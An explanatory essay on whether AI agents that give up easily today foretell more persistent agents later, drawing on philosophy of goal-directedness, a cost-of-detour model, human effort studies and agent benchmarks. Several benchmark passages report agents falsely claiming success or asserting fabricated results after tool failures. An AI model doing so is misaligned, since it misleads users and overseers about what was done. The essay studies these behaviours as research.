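# Why low persistence in weak AI agents may not predict persistence in stronger ones

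## What does it mean for an AI agent to persist or to give up?

An AI agent is persistent if it keeps pursuing an objective after an obstacle, setback or delay. The agents discussed here are programs that use a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) to carry out tasks over many steps, such as repairing software or analysing data. They often stop before they have finished, which is a nuisance for users, and some people also take it as a sign of how later, stronger agents will behave. An agent that never gives up could be very useful or very dangerous, depending on its objective, while one that gives up easily looks harmless.

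Suppose two agents are told to add up last quarter's sales from a spreadsheet and write a one-page summary, but the spreadsheet is missing. One agent looks through the folder, reports that the file does not exist and stops. The other looks through the same folder, notices a database of individual orders, rebuilds the spreadsheet from it and writes the summary.

The scene is invented, but Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) repeatedly tested something similar in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks on a real file system and made a tool fail at a chosen point. One of their nine faults was a "not found" error that retrying could not clear, although every task had another route to the right answer. Under that fault, the agents reached the right result in 58.6% of runs, reported failure or gave no result in 30.3%, and asserted something wrong or unsupported as fact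 in 11.1%. None of the four was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that all three outcomes occurred.

A single run seldom shows why one agent rebuilt the file and the other didn't. The first may have cared more about the summary, in the limited sense that its behaviour was directed more towards producing it. But the other agent may never have noticed the database, or may have noticed it and judged that the rebuild was unlikely to come out right. Its developers may also have trained it to report missing files and leave improvising to people.

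### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are commands it can write and other software can execute. Kaynar and colleagues' agents could read and write files, run shell commands, query databases, send web requests and do arithmetic. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, executes each command it writes, and adds the output to the record the model reads before its next step. This loop ends when the model delivers a final answer, calls a finishing tool, or uses up its step budget. The budget was 20 steps for Kaynar and colleagues and 80 in the coding tests in *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

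So both the model and its harness can determine when work ends. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a comparison of personal-assistant agents, ran one model in several harnesses and kept each harness's own limits. One harness cut the model off after 30 rounds or 300 seconds, while another allowed 1,200 seconds. Some retried a failed call to the model up to three times. The same model might well complete a job in one harness that it leaves unfinished in another. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on artificial drives, goes further and claims that in today's agents, machinery outside the model organises objectives, continuation, evaluation and stopping. That seems too strong for stopping, since in many set-ups the model chooses to call the finishing tool before its budget runs out.

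### A fixed end and varying means

The idea that an obstacle can reveal a goal dates back at least to William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which compares Romeo with iron filings. Filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go around its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. James also describes a frog under an upturned jar of water. Air bubbles would rise and lodge at the top, but the frog swims up, meets the glass, goes back down and escapes under the rim. "Again the fixed end, the varying means!" James wrote. He took the choice of means to a future end as the criterion of mind. We can use the same test without making any claim about mind, by changing the conditions and checking whether the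 route changes while the outcome stays the same.

James's iron filings keep pressing against the card that separates them from the magnet, but they get no closer to it. Kaynar and colleagues' data show a similar pattern for faults that retrying could not clear. Agents that repeated the same visibly failing call three or more times got the right result in 10.9% of runs, against 45.1% for agents that repeated it once or not at all. Repetition need not be the cause, since the faults that were hardest to work around may also have drawn the most retries. James's test also has a limit. Varied means are good evidence that an agent has an end, but their absence is weaker evidence that it has none, since a Romeo with a broken leg would stay at the foot of the wall even if he still wanted to reach Juliet.

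Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, built much the same observation into a general account of goal-directed systems, living or not. According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Nagel identified two essential properties of such systems. Plasticity means that the system can reach its goal by different pathways and from different starting points. Persistence means that it keeps to its course despite outside disturbance, because its parts make compensating adjustments. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it is dropped was a harder case for him, so he added a condition meant to exclude anything that simple physical law brings about. Okasha calls this condition somewhat obscure. The persistence requirement also excludes some processes that an inner program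 controls. Nagel's example, according to Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012), was the knee-jerk reflex, which is not goal-directed because it lacks persistence.

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed ways to measure persistence and plasticity. In their stock example, a passing pod of whales draws a homing torpedo off course, and the torpedo turns back towards the target ship once the whales have gone. They define persistence as how much more likely than chance a thing is to move towards its goal after a disturbance. They tried the measures on bacteria following a chemical trail and on a person following heat, and concluded that persistence and plasticity are matters of degree and partly independent of each other. Their measures need many trajectories, so one early exit by an agent is very little evidence of how persistent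 it is. They also cite the philosopher Douglas Ehring's objection that Nagel's definition requires a system to be able to reach its goal, and so excludes systems that pursue goals they cannot reach. This objection bears directly on weak agents.

Computer scientists sometimes use "persistent" in another sense. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), it describes systems that run for long periods and accumulate state and experience. An agent could do that for months and still give up on every task at the first error message.

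### Persistence, resourcefulness, capability and objective

An agent's objective is the outcome its behaviour is directed at, whether that comes from the prompt or from training. Calling it an objective implies nothing about whether the agent has feelings. Capability is what the agent can do when it fully applies itself. In the missing spreadsheet example, this includes whether it can write a correct database query. Resourcefulness is the range of routes it finds to the same objective. It might think of the database, a backup copy, or the script that produced the file. Each of these is a detour, a less direct route that the agent takes because something blocks the direct one. Persistence is whether it carries on after the error.

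An agent that stops early can appear to lack persistence when the cause is something else. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents handle long patient-advocacy cases, most incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished. But *BABA-Bench* attributes the failures mainly to agents not finding the route to completing the case, which is a lack of resourcefulness or of the capability behind it.

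*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. An agent that does its best with what it has is therefore fully goal-directed even if it fails. Nagel's sense of the term concerns whether a system gets back on course, not how much of its ability it uses to do so.

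The objective is the hardest of these to identify, because the agent may have objectives besides the one in the prompt. If the agent that reported the missing file also had an objective from training never to present reconstructed figures as originals, then it gave up on the summary but persisted in that second objective.

### The forms that giving up takes

Plain stopping is the easiest form of giving up to recognise. In *BABA-Bench*, 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended when the agent called the finishing tool with required work still undone. Only 3% of those 744 runs contained no operation at all, so the agents had nearly always started on the work. Another 219 runs should not be counted as giving up, because the harness ended them when they reached the limit of 150 actions.

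An agent can also hand the work back unfinished. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on whole research projects, describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max wrote down a hypothesis, a rejected alternative and a way to falsify the hypothesis. It then wrote "Ready for your next instruction" and ended its turn after about 65 seconds, without having written any experiment code. Nothing in the task required it to wait for instructions.

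Sometimes an agent is right to hand a task back. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts reporting the failure as the correct response when a necessary tool keeps failing and no other path exists. For each lasting obstacle, Chen and colleagues define what an agent must have seen and tried before it can conclude that only outside help will restore progress. Stopping before that point is a premature handoff, and continuing fruitless attempts after it is over-persistence. If the fault is temporary, stopping before a retry is also premature. The broader term "premature stopping" covers any case in which an agent ends its work or hands it back before reaching the requested result, whether or not it should have continued.

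Some agents stop before finishing a task but report that they have completed it. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents had to get published research software running, the agents themselves ended 102 of the 181 failed runs and reported success in 60 of those 102. In *BABA-Bench*, 233 of 717 clear claims of completion came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. Newer models also make false claims, at very different rates. On the robot-manipulation tasks of *CodeActionBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 3 of 75 attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 13 of 75, though the two ran in different harnesses. Measuring false claims requires a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own report. In *Push Your Agent* (2026), agents must collect a target number of items and a separate program records each accepted item, which lets researchers distinguish a false claim of completion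 from an honest early stop.

An agent that falsely claims to have finished has not always given up. In all 12 of the failed *DeployBench* runs that GPT-5.3-Codex ended itself, the agent made a meaningful check of the software, but it tested the wrong target, tested too leniently, or overlooked a requirement. An agent that misjudges whether the work is done in this way would stop early no matter how firmly it pursued the objective. An agent that skips the check in order to be finished has given up, but its closing message can read the same.

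Reduced effort is the hardest form of giving up to detect. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. Repeated readings would have shown which blocks were tallest. Models that could estimate a block's height reasonably well as a standalone task often took too few readings when it was part of a larger one. They still finished a tower, so a count of abandoned runs would miss the reduced effort. In another of their tasks, the tower collapses partway through and the agent can rebuild it or give up, so its decision is visible.

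### Two claims about low persistence

The inference at issue is roughly that present agents give up easily because they pursue their objectives only weakly, so their successors will also be mild, meaning that obstacles will stop them too. If so, that is good news for safety, since excessive goal-directedness, as Everitt and colleagues note, is a prerequisite for an AI that uses unsafe or unethical means towards a longer-term goal.

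Low persistence does not determine what objective an agent has, or how firmly it holds one. An agent that stops early may have hardly any objective, it may have a firm objective but no workaround worth the effort, or it may have been trained to halt and report. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty as a measurement problem, since consistent failure may come from limited capability rather than an absence of goal-directed behaviour. Low persistence in current models therefore leaves open whether the next generation will persist more, less or about the same.

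The strong claim is that we should expect persistence to rise with capability, because a detour that is slow and risky for a weak agent may be quick and safe for a stronger one with the same objective. Unlike the modest claim, it depends on the objective staying roughly as valuable to the agent and on nothing else, such as a trained readiness to stop, holding persistence down. A separate argument for a similar forecast is that long tasks seem to require steady pursuit of some target.

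One can accept the modest claim and reject the strong one. If several generations of more capable models persisted no more than their predecessors, that would be evidence against the strong claim but not the modest one. The modest claim would be much weaker if agents still stopped when an obvious, clearly allowed workaround would take little effort, because neither the effort required nor inability could explain why they stopped.

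## How can the same objective produce more persistence in a more capable agent?

The strong claim comes down to whether a detour is worth its cost. Take the agent whose spreadsheet is missing, and suppose it could try to rebuild the file from the database. The attempt costs the agent c whether or not it works, and it works with probability p. V is the value of the objective, meaning how much better it is for the agent to reach the objective than to stop. On average, one attempt brings in pV and costs c, so it is worth making when

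pV > c, which is the same as V > c/p.

The quantity c/p is the expected cost of success. If an attempt costs 3 and works one time in four, the agent will need four attempts on average and will pay 12. To see why c/p is the right figure for an agent that can try again, call the value of continuing until success W. The agent pays c, gets V with probability p, and otherwise finds itself exactly where it started, so

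W = −c + pV + (1 − p)W, which gives W = V − c/p.

Under this rule, if a failed attempt changes nothing and the first attempt was worth making, so is the hundredth. An agent that knew c and p exactly would either never start or, if it kept failing, continue until its budget ran out. Real agents often give up after a few tries, so the rule is incomplete. Its main omission is what an agent learns from failing, which is discussed below.

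The rule describes an agent that trades off gains against costs in a roughly consistent way, even if it doesn't calculate any of this. V and c only need to be on the same scale. For a language-model agent, c might reflect the steps an attempt uses from a limited budget, or a preference for short runs learned in training. We can't look up V or c for a real agent, so the rule is mostly useful for comparing agents.

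### Three ways to a cheaper detour

A more capable agent can have a lower c/p than a weaker one for the same V. It may write a database query in one draft when the weaker agent needs five, which lowers c. It may get the query right more often, which raises p. It may also find an approach that the weaker agent misses.

If an agent can retry every route it knows, whether it continues depends on whether the lowest c/p among them is below V. Adding a route can lower that minimum but never raise it. Suppose V is 100 and a weak agent knows two ways to get the sales figures, with expected costs of 160 and 120, so it stops. A stronger agent knows the same two ways but also thinks of looking for a backup copy, at an expected cost of 40, so it continues.

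Some routes are only worth trying once, since the backup is either there or it isn't. In that case, an agent should try every route with a c/p below V, starting with the lowest, and give up when none are left. An agent that knows more routes will take longer to run out of them. It would look more determined to an observer, although it is only more resourceful.

The two agents behave differently at an obstacle only when V lies between their expected costs for the detour. If V is above both costs, both agents take the detour, and if it is below both, neither does.

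### A detour of 20 steps

Suppose V is 100 and a detour has 20 steps, each with a penalty of 1. Any mistake ruins the result, but the agent discovers this only at the end, so every attempt incurs the full penalty of 20.

Suppose two agents value an objective equally, and each attempt at it takes 20 steps. The first gets each step right 90% of the time, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It would need about 164 steps on average to succeed, which is more effort than the objective is worth to it, so it stops. The second gets each step right 99% of the time, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. It would need only about 24 steps on average, so it continues.

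The change between the two is abrupt. With these numbers, the agent continues only if p exceeds 20%, which takes a reliability of about 92.3% per step. At 92% the expected cost is 106 and the agent stops, while at 93% it is 85 and the agent continues. A series of models could therefore improve steadily and still give up at this obstacle every time, until one slightly better model got past it. Across many obstacles of different lengths, the change would be more gradual. The 90% agent would accept detours of up to 16 steps, and the 99% agent would accept up to 56. The 99% agent makes a tenth of the errors but accepts detours only three and a half times as long, because each attempt at a longer detour also takes more steps.

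Using fewer resources per step could achieve the same thing, but each attempt would have to use about 3 units instead of 20 to bring the 90% agent's expected total down to 24 without making it more reliable.

### How far reliability compounds in practice

The example relies on small differences per step compounding into large differences over a whole detour. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, it completes n steps with probability rⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with success rate s is ln(s)/ln(r). For a 50% success rate, that is about 7 steps when r is 90%, 69 when r is 99% and 693 when r is 99.9%.

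They then tested models on a task that needs no planning and almost no knowledge. Each model got a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. It received one word per turn and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, yet even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones that did just as well on a single step.

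Models that reason before answering did far better in a variant with many words in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Gemini one in about 540. All three models date from 2025, and the difference between them would have been hard to notice on a single step.

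Errors were not constant or independent, though. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the conversation history and found that models answering without reasoning then made more mistakes. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse these models did at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. If a failed attempt makes a model's next one less likely to work, giving up after a failure is more sensible than the simple rule implies. A model without this weakness has more reason to try again.

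METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, provides evidence from more realistic work. It measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, security and machine learning. He found that assuming an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human working time explains the results about as well as METR's own curve does. Under this assumption, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. One possible explanation is that long tasks are chains of subtasks, and failing any subtask means failing the whole task.

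The back-of-the-envelope model in *agent economics a botec on feasibility* combines this half-life with the price of running agents. An agent's cost per successful outcome, c/p measured in money, grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's grows in proportion to it. Lower prices therefore extend the range of tasks for which agents are worth using only slightly, while a longer half-life extends it a lot. In this model the user, not the agent, bears the costs, but the arithmetic is the same as for the 20-step detour.

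A failure rate that stays fixed throughout a task fits the evidence poorly. It implies that the task length an agent can manage 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it can manage half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts it between a quarter and a sixth. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted a different curve, in which the risk of failure falls as the agent gets further into a task. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the risk is constant and lower if the risk declines. It was about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people. As models improved, k barely changed, and the gains came from a lower risk at every point in the task.

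A curve that shows an agent's risk of failure falling over time can mislead, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a constant 1%. Nearly all of the agent's successes on long tasks will come from the easier half, so the average risk seems to fall with time even though it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task.

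Repeated runs of the same task can help because they show whether an agent fails at random or on particular tasks. Using such runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk of failure in any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rising risk. That result depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and it disappeared in METR's newer data once the analysis kept only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated. Even if the estimates are right, they might only mean that task difficulty grows faster than human working time.

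If the horizon of the agent that completes the detour 12% of the time is stretched tenfold, its chance of success rises to 81% with a constant risk and to 59% with a shape of 0.6. Both are far above the 20% that makes the detour worthwhile, so in this example the difference doesn't change whether it is worth persisting.

Whether an agent can repair its mistakes matters much more. If the 90% agent noticed each mistake at once and started over, the expected number of steps would drop from 164 to 72, and it would keep going. If it could redo only the failed step, it would need about 22 steps, close to the 20 that the 99% agent would need under the same conditions. Accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to which of two agents will persist, because an agent that makes many errors but catches them may keep going where a more accurate agent that misses its errors gives up. Repairing mistakes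 is also a capability, and METR's comparison of failed runs found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

### When greater capability leads to stopping

The argument so far holds V fixed, but V is the value of reaching the objective minus the value of stopping. Suppose reaching the objective is worth 110 to an agent and stopping is worth 10. If greater capability opens up other work, stopping might be worth 90. V then falls from 100 to 20, below the 99% agent's expected cost of 24, so the agent drops a detour that would have worked four times out of five. Stopping can also become more valuable because the agent is better at handing the problem to the user. If it can explain the problem clearly enough for the user to fix it in a minute, a long workaround may not be worthwhile.

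The argument about extra routes holds only if the stronger agent knows and can use every route that the weaker one knows. New models often come in a new harness, which may lack a tool that the old workaround depended on, and their training may rule out workarounds that the older model used. Greater capability can also remove a route. A weak agent might mistake last year's spreadsheet for the missing one and summarize it. A stronger agent would notice the date and so have one fewer option.

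A new model may also have a different objective, and even a small change in what counts as success matters. If the old model's objective required only a rough total and the new model's requires figures that match the accounts to the penny, p is lower for the new model on the same task. The cost model shows what follows if the objective stays the same, but gives no reason to expect that it will.

Persistence also depends on the agent's own estimate of its chance of success, which may be wrong. If the 99% agent thought it got each step right only 90% of the time, it would stop where the 90% agent stops. A weak agent that overrates itself would persist with detours that aren't worth taking. So gains in capability should increase persistence only if the agent's expectations rise too, and an agent that became more realistic about its chances might well persist less.

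### Learning that a task is impossible

Agents usually don't know whether there is a way around an obstacle. Suppose an agent initially believes a task has a 50% chance of being solvable. Each attempt succeeds with probability p if the task is solvable and always fails if it isn't. The agent gains 10 from success and loses 0.5 per attempt.

Each failure should lower the agent's confidence that the task is solvable. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ if the task is solvable and 1 if it is not. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the task is solvable after n failures as

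q = (1 − p)ⁿ / ((1 − p)ⁿ + 1).

The next attempt succeeds only if the task is solvable and the attempt then solves it, so its chance of success is q × p. It is worth making if qpV > c, which with these numbers means q > 0.05/p. Each further failure lowers q, so an attempt that isn't worth making now won't become worth making later, and the agent can stop for good.

Take an agent with p = 0.5. It needs q to be above 0.1. After three failures q is 1/9, or about 0.11, so it tries a fourth time. After the fourth failure q is 1/17, or about 0.06, and it stops. The same calculation for four agents gives:

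| Chance of success per attempt, if solvable | Confidence needed to go on | Confidence before the last attempt | Confidence after it fails | Attempts before stopping | Share of solvable tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | more than 1 | no attempt | no attempt | 0 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 5 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 4 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 2 | 99% |

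The weakest agent never starts, because its expected cost of success would be 12.5 even if it knew the task was solvable, and success is worth only 10. A somewhat better agent makes five attempts. Beyond that, the number of attempts falls as capability rises, because a failure is stronger evidence that the task is unsolvable when the agent would normally have succeeded. An agent that succeeds on nine out of ten attempts at solvable tasks has good reason to suspect, after two failures, that this one can't be solved.

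So the most capable agent here would give up sooner than two weaker ones with the same objective on a task that turns out to be impossible. It would still solve nearly all of the solvable tasks, while the agent that tried five times would solve little more than half. If we used the number of attempts to measure how much each agent valued the result, we would rank these two in the wrong order.

The numbers depend on the starting odds. An agent that was certain that a solution existed would never stop, provided p was above 0.05. The numbers also depend on whether the attempts differ enough to count as separate evidence. Sending the same command five times to a permanently broken tool shows that this command doesn't work, but shows very little about whether another approach would.

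### Effort and ability in people

Psychologists have tested a similar rule on people for decades. In *The Intensity of Motivation*, Brehm and Self (1989) distinguish potential motivation, which is the most effort a person would be willing to make, from the effort they actually make. Potential motivation depends on how much the person needs the outcome, how valuable it is, and how likely they think it is that the right action would bring it about. Actual effort depends on how hard the task is, because people tend not to use more energy than they need to. It rises with difficulty until the task is either impossible for the person or requires more effort than they are willing to make, and then it drops.

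Potential motivation corresponds roughly to V. Someone with high potential motivation may still make little effort because the task is easy or looks impossible.

Most of the experiments use systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure after each heartbeat, as a measure of effort, because it tends to rise when the nervous system prepares the body for action. In a 1986 experiment that Brehm and Self review, people could win a pen by memorising 2, 6 or 20 three-letter nonsense strings in two minutes. Those who faced 20 strings rated their chance of success at 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 10. Just before the task began, systolic pressure had risen most in the people who faced 6 strings. Heart rate and diastolic pressure, the lowest pressure between beats, did not show this pattern, so the evidence from this experiment comes from one measure out of three.

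In an earlier experiment, from 1978, people had to release a key quickly after a tone to avoid an electric shock. One group had to react within 400 milliseconds and succeeded in 671 of 680 trials. Another had to react within 200 milliseconds and succeeded in 30 of 646. A third group had to keep getting faster, which was hard but still possible. Heart rate and systolic blood pressure rose most in this third group.

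These experiments varied the task, but the argument about AI agents concerns varying the agent's ability. *Interactive Influence of Self-Reported Ability and Avoidant Task Demand* (Wright, 1994) compared people who described themselves as good or bad at maths. They could avoid an unpleasant noise by doing well on problems described as easy, difficult or extremely difficult. Among people who thought they were bad at maths, systolic blood pressure just before the test was highest for the difficult problems and lower for the extremely difficult ones. Among people who thought they were good at it, blood pressure tended to keep rising with difficulty. On the hardest problems, the more confident people tended to show more effort, although everyone was trying to avoid the same noise.

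This is close to the pattern the cost model predicts, but the participants weren't assigned their ability at random. People who are good at maths may also care more about doing well at it. Brehm and Self raise this problem with a 1974 experiment in which people had 20 minutes to do as many of 252 arithmetic problems as they could. The experimenter told some that 95% of people should succeed and others that 50% should. People with a strong drive to achieve did better when they thought the task was harder, and people with a weak drive did better when they thought it was easier. The experimenter attributed this to how able they thought they were, but Brehm and Self note that a difference in motivation could have produced the same result. Comparing two AI models that differ in training raises much the same problem.

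Tiring people out makes them temporarily less able. *Fatigue and the Intensity of Behavioral Restraint* (Wright, Mlynski and Carbajal, 2018) describes several experiments that did this. In one, participants walked on a treadmill for 10 minutes in a vest that weighed either 5 or 25 pounds. They then cycled for 10 minutes and could win a small prize for keeping up either 40 or 60 turns of the pedals a minute. Systolic blood pressure rose more in the group that had worn the heavier vest when the speed was easy, but more in the fresher group when it was hard. The pattern was the same in an experiment on mental fatigue, where people did an easy or a demanding counting task and then maths problems on which they had to reach either the 30th or the 80th percentile. Everyone within each experiment was offered the same prize, so it's hard to explain the reversal by a difference in how much the groups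 wanted it.

In another experiment, they also varied the value of trying. Tired and fresh participants had to match or beat half of the previous participants at mental arithmetic, and success would give them either a 98% or a 2% chance of a prize. The tired participants showed more effort than the fresh ones when the chance was 98% and slightly less when it was 2%, though the second difference was not reliable. Tired people would put in the extra work if it was likely to win them the prize, as we'd expect if V sets the limit on how much effort they accept.

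Expectations can also change when people give up. In *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, Gendolla (2025) reports that people in a sad mood find the same task harder than people in a happy mood do. Those in a sad mood put more effort into easy tasks and less into difficult ones, so low mood worked rather like low ability. On obviously impossible tasks, effort was low regardless of mood. Gendolla counts more than 150 published studies with cardiovascular measures that support the basic theory.

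These studies measure how hard people try over a few minutes, not how long they keep going, and the theory behind them assumes that the body conserves energy. An AI agent will conserve effort only if its training or its budget gives it a reason to. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the general argument than for any particular AI forecast. They do show that a less able person can withdraw from a task at a point where a more able person with the same incentive keeps trying. On easy tasks, though, the less able person often tries harder, so more effort doesn't always mean more ability or a more valued goal.

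People's own reports of how much they want something aren't conclusive either. In *Task Difficulty, Cardiovascular Response, and the Magnitude of Goal Valence*, 64 young women expected an easy, a moderately difficult or an extremely difficult memory task, with a small reward for doing well. Their systolic blood pressure and their ratings of how attractive the goal was were both highest for the moderately difficult task. So the value people put on a goal can drop when the goal looks out of reach. The cost model treats V and c/p as separate quantities, but in people, at least, they are not entirely separate.

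### Persisting for longer than it pays

People also often persist with a goal when the costs and benefits favor stopping. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews experiments in which participants stuck with a goal after a better alternative had appeared. In one experiment, adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who learned the costs afterward tended to keep their choice, although they had not yet invested anything in it. The usual explanation for such persistence, the sunk-cost effect, does not fit this result because it depends on what people have already invested.

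This stubbornness is selective. People will drive to another shop for lasagne sheets rather than cook something else, much as James's Romeo changes his route but not his destination. They still notice when their own goal loses value, but they pay less and less attention to the alternatives. Holton and colleagues suggest that this makes sense outside the laboratory, because constantly reconsidering takes mental effort, and a settled goal protects people from passing temptations and keeps them motivated when the real benefits are distant or hard to see.

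Two of the mechanisms they discuss fit easily into the cost model. Choosing a goal may add a bonus to everything that serves it, which raises V directly. Or it may make a person overlook the alternatives, which raises V by making stopping look worse than it is. In both cases the person persists more without becoming more capable, and an AI agent that acquired a similar habit in training could do the same.

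## Why do current agents stop early?

An agent may stop before it finishes because it can't find a workable route, has lost track of its progress, has little chance of success, or is short of steps or memory. Its training may have left it with a habit of stopping, or its harness may include an instruction to stop. It may also place little value on reaching the objective. Greater capability would remove only some of these causes, so any forecast about persistence depends on which ones made the agent stop. Transcripts of failed runs are rarely enough to identify them. A better test is to change one suspected cause, keep the rest fixed and check whether the agent gets further.

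### Losing track of progress

In PushBench, a benchmark that *Push Your Agent* introduced in May 2026, an agent must collect many items that are each fairly easy to find. It searches a copy of one of three open-source Python projects for items that meet a criterion, such as being test or documentation files, and submits their identifiers. The run is complete only when a checking program has accepted at least N different valid items, where N is 10, 25, 50 or 100. The agent has 30 steps to find 10 items and 180 steps to find 100, and it can submit several items in one step.

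PushBench distinguishes two ways an agent can stop before reaching N. It counts a false completion when the agent claims to have finished, and premature stopping when the agent asks the user for help or ends the run without claiming success. The term "premature stopping" would usually cover both.

Three OpenAI models each attempted 36 of these tasks in two harnesses, a purpose-built one and one based on LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. Each harness ran with three different controllers, the part that decides what happens to the model's requests. The ordinary controller carries out whatever the model asks. A second one refuses to end the run until the agent has reached N. The third also keeps a record of what the agent has submitted and which pages of search results it has seen. It drops duplicates and moves a repeated search on to the next unseen page. The share of tasks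 completed was:

| Model | Harness | Ordinary controller | Early exits blocked | Progress tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | purpose-built | 3% | 8% | 72% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | LangGraph | 8% | 3% | 72% |
| gpt-4.1 | purpose-built | 31% | 33% | 72% |
| gpt-4.1 | LangGraph | 31% | 39% | 72% |
| gpt-5.4 | purpose-built | 31% | 47% | 69% |
| gpt-5.4 | LangGraph | 17% | 22% | 78% |

Blocking the agents' exits improved results by at most 17 percentage points, which suggests that unwillingness to continue was not their only problem. Agents that couldn't leave often spent their remaining steps repeating work. In the purpose-built harness with the ordinary controller, 88% of gpt-4.1-mini's submissions were duplicates, compared with 11% of gpt-5.4's.

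Tracking progress helped far more and almost erased the differences between the models, but some of that gain came from the controller itself. In a test with gpt-4.1, a version that filtered duplicates and remembered pages but did not save previously seen items for submission reached only 44%.

In LangGraph with the ordinary controller, the model that stopped early most often found more valid items than the one that never did. gpt-4.1-mini never stopped prematurely, gpt-4.1 did so in 8% of runs, and gpt-5.4 in 58%, so by this measure alone the newest model was the least persistent. gpt-5.4 found about 12 valid items on average, while gpt-4.1-mini found about 5 despite using its whole budget in 92% of runs. The smaller model kept going without finding a more effective approach.

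Most of gpt-5.4's submissions in that harness were duplicates too, so it may have stopped because its steps were no longer producing anything. When LangGraph gave it a memory of its earlier actions, its premature stops fell to 28% and its success rate rose to 72%. The same memory left gpt-4.1-mini's success rate at 6%. A more capable model therefore seems better able to use a record of its progress, but it still needs the harness to keep that record.

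A second set of PushBench tasks asks for 3 to 20 small pieces of work, such as checking a data file or repairing a file's metadata. None of the three models completed any of the 24 tasks with the ordinary controller or with exits blocked. A controller that steered the agent back to unfinished pieces raised success to 50% for gpt-4.1-mini, 29% for gpt-4.1 and 25% for gpt-5.4, the opposite of the order we'd expect from their general ability. Without that controller or an added memory, gpt-5.4 got no pieces accepted. Typical failures included inspecting the same piece repeatedly and never submitting it, so the models may have struggled more with the procedure than with the work itself. False completions occurred in only two of the 24 combinations of model and set-up, in 17% of runs for each.

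Off-the-shelf coding agents did better, but still failed most of the longer searches. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI running gpt-5.4 each completed 7 of 9 searches for 50 items, but only 3 of 9 for 100. A prompt with a checklist for tracking accepted items, past searches and the number remaining did not change either result. If the risk of failure per item were constant, each agent should have completed about 5 of the 9 searches for 100 items. Both did worse, but nine searches are too few to conclude that the risk rises.

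### Finding no workable route

Some agents stop, or go round in circles, because they haven't worked out how their surroundings behave. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *OdysseyArena*, put agents in environments with hidden rules. In one, the agent has to turn on every light in a network where switching one light can change others. They read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that in 38 the agent had settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives properly. In 27 it had failed to use information it had already gathered, and in 13 it kept repeating invalid actions. Poor planning appeared in only 2. (A run could have several of these faults.)

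When Xu and colleagues told models the rules of the lights puzzle, the leading models solved nearly every case. They could already carry out a solution but could not find one without being told the rules. Greater capability should help, since discovering rules is itself a capability.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about planning. In more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models, planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks got longer. The disagreement may be partly about labels, because the paper counts choosing the wrong next action as a planning failure. Either way, the agents in both sets of failures lacked something they needed to succeed, so they would have failed however much the objective was worth.

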